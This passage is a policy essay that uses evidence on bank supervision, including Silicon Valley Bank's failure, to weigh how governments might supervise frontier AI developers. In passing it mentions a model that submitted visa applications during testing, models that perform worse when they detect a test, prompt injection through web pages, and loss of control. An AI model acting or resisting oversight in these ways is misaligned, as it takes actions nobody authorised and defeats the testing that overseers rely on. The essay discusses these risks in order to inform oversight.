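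The method also cannot assess the largest banks, because there are no low-ranked banks of similar size to compare them with. The biggest company in the matched group had just under $100 billion in assets. The evidence is therefore weakest for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

### How inspections bring losses to light

A bank that wants to look healthy can put off admitting that a borrower will not repay. Several studies suggest that much of an inspection's effect comes from ending such delays.

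Each year, Italy's central bank lists the banks eligible for inspection, and an unpublished algorithm chooses which of them will get an unannounced visit. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice as close to random and compares inspected mutual banks, which are small local lenders, with eligible ones that were not inspected. Within a quarter of a visit, the inspected banks had raised the stock of loans they classed as bad by about 3.6 per cent and their provisions for losses by 3.8 per cent. These loans were already bad before the visit, but the banks had not reported them as such.

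Lending by the inspected banks fell by about 2.3 per cent and took seven quarters to recover. The entire reduction was in lending to struggling firms, while healthier and newer firms received more credit. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more internal control staff. The researchers knew the algorithm's ranking only for the banks it had chosen, so they could not directly confirm that the other banks were equivalent, but the two groups had moved in parallel before the inspections. A similar study of Portugal's largest banks, *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, also found that inspections reduced lending to failing firms. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) found a comparable response in Brazil when the central bank followed up on inconsistencies that its software had detected in banks' data.

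The result also depends on who examines the bank. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered US banks, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades. While they were in charge, banks reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits, although these effects were small and lending did not grow more slowly. Some of the figures began to move two quarters before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks were adjusting their books in advance of the stricter examination. The Italian banks could not do this because they had no inspection date to prepare for.

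The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected to an earlier draft that harsher examiners are not necessarily better, and that state and federal officials confer so closely that it makes little sense to credit a rating to one of them. Conferring should make ratings more similar, yet a large gap remained, which weakens the second objection. Agarwal and colleagues answered the first with evidence that states with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures. They also found that a bank was about 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank" later if the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. But a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so this test partly checks ratings against other ratings. Failures are a better test, though states differ in many other ways, and the researchers accept that they have not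 proved that leniency caused the failures.

The number of bank failures is a poor measure of whether supervision makes banks safer, because strict supervision can increase it. A good inspection exposes a bank's bad loans, so the bank looks worse afterwards and may fail sooner. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that US supervisors foresee most failures, and that a bank typically fails because supervisors decide to close it once its accounts show too little capital. Those accounts depend partly on the supervisors, who make troubled banks recognise their losses. Using differences in strictness during the global financial crisis that did not stem from the banks themselves, Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision made closure faster and more likely. It also reduced dividends and the cost of each failure to the insurance fund.

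### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors who can see a problem may still do too little about it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, tripled its assets to about $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in US history.

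Federal Reserve examiners knew about several of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. In November 2021 they issued six findings on its ability to raise cash under stress, including problems with its stress tests and emergency funding plan. In May 2022 they issued three more, on board oversight, risk management and internal audit. They lowered the bank's ratings in August 2022 and started work on a memorandum of understanding, a stronger private measure, but had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. The bank then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

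Sixteen months passed between the findings on cash and the run, about as long as the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed took, on average, to close a finding in the early 2010s. The pace was therefore normal for bank supervision. But the examiners' timetable suited a bank whose loans go bad over several years, and this bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

Examiners were even slower to act on interest-rate risk, which did the most damage. For years, the bank's own model had shown this risk exceeding the bank's internal limits. In 2022 managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which made the risk look smaller without changing what the bank owned. Examiners did not issue a finding on the modelling until November 2022.

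In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed first the bank's board and managers, and then its own supervisors, who had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not done enough to get known problems fixed. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". He attributed this partly to a change in policy after 2018, when Congress and the Federal Reserve relaxed the requirements for banks of this size and, in his account, encouraged less assertive supervision.

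Critics accept that supervision failed but dispute this explanation. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the bank regulation blog bankregblog, called the report's most interesting conclusions "also the most nebulous". A change in tone is hard to document, and Barr was already arguing for stricter rules at the institution he was reviewing. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* put more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. Those did set off the losses, but they hit every bank that held long-term bonds, and examiners are supposed to find the banks that such a shock would hurt most.

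In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness made a more damaging criticism, arguing that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and lost sight of the core financial risks, so tougher supervision of the same kind would not help. The 31 findings give this some support, because a bank with that many tasks can work hard and still put off fixing the problem that destroys it. But the six findings of November 2021 concerned the kind of emergency that destroyed the bank, so examiners had found the right problem in that instance. They treated it as one item among many, set no deadline short enough to matter, and did not restrict the bank's growth in the meantime.

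Nobody can know whether a quicker memorandum would have saved the bank, because a single failure has no comparison group. A quicker one might have made managers raise capital in 2022, when investors were calmer, or it might have changed very little.

### What examinations cost

Supervision needs a lot of skilled people. By the later years of the savings and loan crisis, according to Kandrac and Schlusche, each supervisor normally handled no more than three institutions. At that rate, the Dallas district would have needed more than 160 supervisors for its 500 institutions, but for a time it had two. The losses they estimate were many times what such a staff would have cost, but they come from an extreme case in a bad decade.

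Examination also costs banks money. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' running costs, relative to revenue, were higher while federal examiners were in charge. They also found that when alternating examinations replaced yearly examinations by both state and federal officials in the 1990s, costs fell and profits rose slightly, but banks also held a little less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, found a similar trade-off at 91 holding companies after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018: the large banks that benefited had lower compliance costs and higher profits, but took more risk. That study concerns rules more than examination. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer attention did not reduce profits, so the cost to a bank may be small once it has the staff and systems that supervisors expect.

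These studies record supervisors' hours but not the time executives spend responding to them, which is harder to measure. The demands on executives' attention must grow with the number of findings. At Silicon Valley Bank, the same few executives had to deal with 31 findings while the bank's main problem was growing.

The evidence on whether strict supervision reduces lending is mixed. The Italian banks cut credit temporarily and only to struggling firms, which arguably helped the local economy after some initial job losses. Correia and colleagues found that strict supervision can reduce credit in a crisis, when sound borrowers may be unable to borrow elsewhere. In the United States, neither the rotation study nor the comparison of district rankings found a significant fall in loan growth. The harm seems to depend on when supervisors are strict, and to be greatest when they become strict during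 a crisis.

Examinations can also give false reassurance. Before the European Central Bank took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it reviewed the quality of their assets. *Stressed Banks?* found that the banks sold risky securities once they knew the review was coming and bought risky securities again after it ended. Investment funds and other non-banks bought much of what the banks sold, so some of the risk had only moved. CSBS pointed out that supervisors had never classed any of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in the 2008 crisis as a "problem" bank. CSBS had an interest in mentioning this, because it was defending state supervisors against a charge of leniency, but the fact is still a reason to doubt ratings. Silicon Valley Bank's overall rating was satisfactory until August 2022.

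### What may apply outside banking

The effect of supervisory attention is probably not specific to banks. Managers took more risk when inspection was unlikely and stopped when people with authority arrived. The visiting examiners in the Dallas district in 1986 had this effect without knowing the institutions, which is encouraging for a new supervisor in any industry, although they did already know how to recognize a bad property loan.

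The need to escalate should also apply to AI supervision, and may be greater where harm can arrive quickly. Inspectors in Italy could make a bank reclassify a loan, and the effect showed within three months. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had comparable access and recorded much of what was wrong, but each escalation took months to prepare. An AI supervisor could decide in advance which findings lead to immediate restrictions on an activity, and how long a company has before the next step follows automatically.

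Other parts of the evidence depend on conditions that few industries share. An Italian inspector can show that a borrower is 90 days behind on a loan, and an insurance fund can calculate how much a bank failure cost. Inspectors don't have such figures when the feared harm is rare or has never happened.

The banking studies also needed many years and many companies. Hirtle and colleagues used 24 years of data that included three recessions, and found most of the benefit in the bad years. Kandrac and Schlusche could compare hundreds of institutions and thousands of commercial banks. Neither method would work with five or six AI companies that are all different and change every few months, so a supervisor could operate for a decade without anyone being able to measure its effect. Part of the Italian approach might still work on a small scale. Inspectors could choose at random which controls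 to test and when, then check whether the tested controls improve more than the rest.

All of these studies compare more supervision with less in an industry that already has detailed rules. The savings institutions around Dallas still had capital requirements and limits on what they could buy when their supervisors left. None of the studies shows what examiners achieve where a company largely sets its own limits.

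## Deciding whether to supervise AI developers, and which ones

The bank studies cannot show whether governments should begin supervising a new industry. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* proposes a test for that decision, which would permit supervision only where no other approach to regulation can achieve the government's aim, the aim is important enough to outweigh the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim.

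Wills concludes that frontier developers meet every criterion for supervision. That conclusion depends heavily on his stated aim, which is to reduce serious risks while keeping the benefits of innovation. Supervision suits a government that wants both and does not yet know what rules to write. A government could ban large training runs if it cared only about the risks, or leave the companies alone if it cared only about innovation.

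### What the alternatives would reveal

A government has several other ways to oversee a developer, and it can combine them. They differ in how much they reveal and in who decides what to reveal.

| Approach | What outsiders learn | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Safety policies, summaries of tests, reported incidents | The company, within the terms of any disclosure law |
| External audit paid for by the company | Whatever the contract lets the auditor see and publish | Mostly the company |
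| Liability | Documents and testimony, usually after somebody has suffered harm | The courts and whoever sues |
| Insurance | What the insurer wants to know before it offers cover | The insurer, if the company needs the cover |
| Fixed rules | Whether the company meets the requirements on a list | The legislature or agency that wrote the list |
| Pre-release testing | How a nearly finished model performs on chosen tests | The tester, and whoever sets the standards |
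| Supervision | Internal papers, staff's own accounts, systems already in use | The supervisor |

External review has moved fastest in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

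Supervisors would also keep such evidence from the public, so secrecy alone is not a reason to prefer them to METR. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A supervisor faced with such ambiguity could demand more data and delay a project until it arrived, whereas METR had access only by agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could eventually see as much as a bank examiner does, but the company could end their access.

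Some proposals would keep private reviewers but have the government authorise them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses regulatory markets, where licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies. Either scheme could draw on expertise that governments lack. But a developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one, so officials would have to check the regulators' work, which would be hard to do well without inspecting some developers directly.

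Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what they own. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company is what lawyers call judgment-proof. It can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on precautions that would remove the risk, although society would be $8 billion better off if it did.

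An insurer could correct part of this by inspecting the company and charging more where controls are weak. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that do not arise from the sale of a product, because market pressure does little to prevent them. He does not expect a suitable market to form by itself. The government would have to require cover for catastrophic risks, encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual, and stop developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, does not compare insurance with direct supervision. The two could work together, since an insurer selling mandatory cover to only a few customers would need oversight too.

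Fixed rules tend to go out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how this happens with his own company's safety policy. He writes that under a rigid list, minor requirements can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its policy when it notices this, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

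### The case for testing models like aircraft

Amodei nevertheless called for binding rules in the essay, published in June 2026. He had previously favoured transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. His main evidence is that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

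Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorised private body, would test powerful models for their risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release if the danger was unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

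Certifying models before release would give the government a power that no disclosure law provides, just as a model is about to reach millions of people. It fits internal use less well, because an aircraft design stays mostly the same after certification, while a developer can keep changing a system that its own researchers use every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) draw a similar contrast between medicines and finance in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like finance.

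Anthropic's full proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay, partly meets this objection. It would also require a company to report regularly on its overall risks, undergo review by an independent evaluator, and give a government agency details of its security on request. Officials would still mostly read what the company and its evaluator had written.

The other objection to rules like these is that they protect the largest companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls this a "compliance moat" because large developers can absorb the cost of complying and small ones cannot. Anthropic is a large developer, so it might benefit from the rules it proposes. Its proposal exempts companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue unless they spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, which removes the burden from most start-ups. But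 a challenger that has just crossed either threshold would have to build a compliance department while trying to catch up. Supervision could have the same effect, or a worse one if examiners came to treat the largest company's practices as the standard for everyone.

The alternatives therefore address much of the danger from released models. They leave the largest gap when a company uses a model internally and the important question is why its managers accepted a risk. Wills's claim that no alternative is adequate is persuasive in those cases. The claim is harder to judge for released models, because no government has yet run a full system of mandatory testing with the power to block releases.

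### Whether the danger justifies official discretion

Discretion has drawbacks even when officials are honest. Wills accepts that companies may not know how to comply, that officials may hold back useful products or turn to less important problems, and that the secrets they collect will attract hackers. Officials may also grow too close to the companies. Ordinary commercial harm would not justify these drawbacks, since customers can sue or go elsewhere. The argument depends on systemic risk, the possibility that one company's failure, or a weakness shared by several, causes serious harm far beyond them.

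AI companies can share weaknesses even though they do not lend to one another as banks do. They may use similar model designs, the same cloud providers and the same tests, and staff move between them. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that works on one developer's system and then on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Someone who could see reports from all the companies would notice the pattern sooner. This is mostly a hope for now because, as Mehta acknowledges, it took decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure such connections in banking, and no equivalent measurements exist for AI.

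Harm could also spread through customers' dependence on a few systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that is used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and public agencies and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker could make it malfunction in many places at once by hiding instructions in web pages it reads. This could do damage even if the underlying model had no unusual abilities, just as a payment system can cause chaos by stopping.

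Losing control of an AI model is a risk with no close equivalent in banking. If a developer uses a model to write code, train successors and watch for security breaches, a model with the wrong aims could compromise all of that work. Later models, including ones the company sells, could inherit the fault, and the people responsible for finding it might be relying on the faulty model for their evidence.

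In April 2026, officials saw an example of a shared weakness, though it was in the software of organizations other than AI developers. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Anthropic found in internal tests that Claude Mythos Preview could discover hidden flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic held the model back from general release, briefed senior federal officials and gave selected companies supervised access so that they could repair their systems.

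On 7 April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They also invited the head of JPMorgan, who could not attend. The meeting produced no rule, written record or public statement. In a commentary for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah objects that the bankers left with a serious warning but no idea what they had to do about it. He wants the agencies to give each bank a confidential written summary for its board's risk committee.

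Both supporters and opponents of supervision can cite the episode. Officials had no power to inspect the developer, but they learned about the danger in time because Anthropic chose to tell them. A supporter of voluntary arrangements could call that a success. But the officials could summon the bankers at short notice because they already supervised the banks, and they had no comparable relationship with Anthropic. They also had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of what the model could do. Another developer might have told them later, or might have kept using the model internally without telling anyone.

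Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. On this view, a government with a limited number of skilled people might do better to have them repair hospital software or prepare for disease outbreaks than read a developer's memos.

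Advocates of resilience have a strong point about the Mythos case, where repairing the flaws protected people against every model that could find them. Resilience helps less against a danger that nobody outside the company knows about. Anthropic recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and replacing old software, but concedes that the plans for loss of control and automated research are much less developed. Supervisors could tell the people working on resilience what to prepare for, which makes supervision and resilience easier to combine than to rank, although they will compete for the same staff.

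### Whether supervision could work here

Continuous supervision by a dedicated team is expensive, and the United States uses it in full mainly for 54 nuclear power plants and eight very large banking groups. Several features of those industries help explain why, and frontier AI shares most of them.

Companies that know exactly what officials will check can prepare for the check and neglect everything else, which is harder to do when an official may ask for anything. The problem extends to AI models themselves, since some perform worse on tests when they detect that they are being tested, as Mehta notes. AI developers are also so complicated that an outsider needs months to understand one, and conditions inside them can change between annual inspections. The possible harm is large enough to justify paying for permanent staff, and there are few companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan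 counted five to ten US developers at the frontier in 2025. If many more companies reach that level, a government will have to reserve full teams for some of them.

These similarities show that supervision would be useful and affordable, but not that supervisors would know what to do. The comparison with banks is weakest on that point.

Bank examiners have an agreed measure to argue about. A bank's capital is what remains when its debts are subtracted from its assets, and although banks can flatter the figures, an accountant can trace them. Mehta proposes a counterpart for AI called effective compute-at-risk:

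ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A and R are scores from 0 to 1, A for how independently the model can act and R for how many people and systems it can affect. For a model with C of 10^26 operations, an evaluator who scores autonomy at 0.8 and reach at 0.1 gets a product of 8 × 10^24. Another who scores it at 0.4 and 0.05 gets 2 × 10^24, a quarter as much, because the two judged the model differently.

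Mehta recognises that companies would exploit this. Banks did the same with their own risk estimates, and international standards now prevent those estimates from lowering a bank's risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure a standard method gives. He proposes that AI developers publish a standardised score beside their own. This would reveal any disagreement between the two scores, but not which was closer to the real danger. Mehta concedes that critics could say the exercise only looks rigorous and gives false assurance.

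Banks also get deposit insurance and access to central bank loans in return for submitting to examination, and AI developers get neither. A legislature could create an exchange, and Wills suggests one when he proposes to prohibit certain activities, such as very large training runs, unless the company accepts supervision. But in that case the company receives only permission to do what it was doing already. The justification has to be the danger to other people, as it is for a chemical plant. (If a developer became so important that everyone expected the government to rescue it, it would be getting a form of public insurance without having agreed to anything in return.)

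The last difference is that an AI developer's failure may be harder to contain than a bank's. Regulators can close a failed bank, pay its insured depositors and sell it, and a central bank can lend to other banks. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a dangerous model that had spread beyond its developer's control might be impossible to retrieve. This strengthens the argument for examining developers early, and it also means that an examiner who misses a problem may not get another chance to catch it.

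The least certain part of the test is therefore whether supervision could achieve its aim. Wills proposes that officials start by gathering information, building expertise and spreading good practice between developers, and intervene more heavily if serious risks appear. That is sensible as long as they have the legal power to stop an activity from the start. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors diagnosed the problems correctly, but this did little good because their next step took months to prepare.

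### Company thresholds and model thresholds

A legislature that decides to supervise AI developers has to specify which ones. Many laws and proposals start from the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and is meant for a handful of developers. These developers would make confidential disclosures to the federal government, which could go to court to halt development or internal use.

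Training operations are an attractive measure because a company can estimate them before a model exists. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described them as an imperfect proxy for risk, and better algorithms keep making the proxy worse. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and that such a threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

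A law with that threshold could still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" leaves room for some larger models. A single model above the threshold would be enough if the law covers any company that has ever trained one.

So the law needs one rule for which companies it covers and another for which models its duties apply to. Suppose it covers companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, much as California's and New York's laws do. Suppose it also requires those companies to test each "frontier model", defined as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies below are invented.

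| Company | Largest training run | Newest model | Revenue | AI research spending | Does the law cover the company? | Must it test its newest model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | $4 billion | $6 billion | Yes | No |
| B | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $2 billion | No | No |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | No | No |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | No | No |

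Company A's newest model is its best, even though it used only about a third of the computing power, because A's algorithms have improved. The law covers A but not this model, which matters most. B may be just as advanced, but the law does not cover it at all. C is a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its models for its own research.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. That would cover the newest models of A, B and C but leave out D. (In the example, all of B's revenue comes from AI.) According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

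The improvement may not last. If a developer needs only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, A's original 2 × 10^26 operations fall to about 7 × 10^25 after one year, 2 × 10^25 after two and 7 × 10^24 after three. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower extends coverage of a given capability by only about two years. The number of models above any fixed threshold is also likely to grow as the largest developers keep building. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The threshold can therefore catch too many ordinary models while missing a few efficient and dangerous ones.

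It is also not always clear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or the computation lost when a training run failed and had to restart. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, when it works on a task. *More compute, more capability* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents solved harder tasks when allowed to use more computing power while working on them.

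Other measures of a model also have faults. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on it. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, but a company that did not want to be supervised would then have a reason not to look for them.

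For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company, such as a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. Spending changes less abruptly than model design, and legislators understand it better. Examiners could also look at dangers not tied to a particular model, such as poor vetting of staff or a badly protected algorithmic secret. A company might try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and with so few developers the attempt would be easy to spot.

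Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would miss a small company that cheaply built a dangerous model, and that they have no very good answer for a world in which such abilities have spread widely. Supervision may be the wrong tool for that world, since no agency could put a team inside hundreds of companies. For the few large developers, a spending threshold is the better basis for supervision, with a training threshold as a second way to qualify. Once a company qualifies, the supervisor should have access to all of its models, whatever their size.

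### Models that never leave the company

The choice matters most for models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator can show that it has authority over a model only if it knows how the company trained the model, what the model can do and how staff use it, but the regulator cannot demand that information until it has shown its authority. They point to a federal bill that would let officials request code, training data and model weights but gives them no way to find developers they don't already know about.

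A threshold based on the company's size mostly avoids this circularity, because spending is easier to trace than a model. A developer that spends billions has investors, landlords and chip suppliers, and it files accounts or tax returns, so officials can establish that it is large without knowing anything about its models. They can then require a list of every significant model in use, with its purpose, permissions and the person responsible for it, as bank examiners have long done with banks' financial models.

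New York's law requires large developers to register. Kwon and Casper regard this as a partial solution because the register shows who the developers are but not which systems they run internally. An inventory would list those systems, but the developer would compile it, so examiners would have to check it against records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as logs of computer use, electricity bills and staff accounts. A developer could still conceal a model, but it would have to falsify several sets of records and persuade a number of employees to keep quiet.

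### Naming companies one by one

The United States has also tried selecting companies individually. After the government rescued the insurer AIG in the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires votes from two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the secretary. The Council used this power on AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and, in December 2014, the life insurer MetLife.

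MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and considered only what would follow. The court also criticised the Council for failing to estimate the losses MetLife's collapse would cause others, and for refusing to consider what supervision would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by that October the Council had released the other three companies.

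Politics has disrupted the designation system as much as the courts have. The Council made designation easier in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that. Mehta takes this as evidence that even established regimes change with political cycles. He still proposes stricter requirements for "systemically important AI institutions", meaning developers whose failure would harm many others, and wants companies to be able to challenge the label in court.

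Designation would be useful for company B or C, which a formula might miss. As the main way of choosing companies, it would be slow, and developers would probably sue over each decision and carry on training in the meantime. It would be better to cover large developers automatically, based on their spending, and keep designation for exceptions. The legislature should also say whether the agency has to weigh the cost to the company, since that question helped decide the MetLife case. If the agency's guidance commits it to estimating the probability of a catastrophic accident, it will probably lose its first case, because nobody can yet produce an estimate they could defend in court. It would be safer for the agency to commit to documenting what a developer's models can do, how many people depend on them and how well the company protects them.

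## Giving inspectors a legal right of access

After deciding which companies to cover, a legislature must specify what officials may demand from them. Four details determine how effective a right of access is: who may ask, what they may ask for, whether some event must occur before they can ask, and what the penalty is for refusing. Existing arrangements for AI developers differ on all four. The hypothetical developer whose executives set aside a failed weapons test and gave the model to their research staff is a useful case for comparing them because it has not released anything or harmed anyone.

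### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

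1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above.

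These layers largely match a bank's three lines of defence, external auditor and board committee, but the accord has no equivalent of the government bank examiner. Federal law requires the accountants who audit larger insured banks to agree to hand over their working papers if a regulator asks. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no official has a right to see it.

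The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies will also hire them up to a month before setting the standards, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first.

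A company that broke these promises would face no penalty under the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Until then, the most likely legal risk is a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over misleading public claims. Such a case would come only after the company had broken its promise.

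The task force may produce something firmer. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks that include "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees one such organisation, FINRA, a private body that inspects stockbrokers' records and can expel brokers. FINRA can enforce its demands because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. Without a similar law, a developer could leave an AI body rather than comply with its demands.

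Officials have asked for more than the accord offers. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The task force responded by telling AI companies to report and fix such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but named no penalty, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

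Federal officials also test some models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an August White House meeting with the main developers produced a further voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government did not publish.

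Critics doubt that this is really "voluntary". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the president has taken control of releases through the equivalent of a licensing regime, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. This argument has some merit, since a developer that sells to the government and needs its goodwill has good reasons to agree to a request. But informal pressure works best on large, visible decisions such as a release date. An official who wants one memo about an internal model has to know the memo exists and then hope the company hands it over. The company, in turn, has no statute to cite if the request is unreasonable.

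### Reporting laws in California and New York

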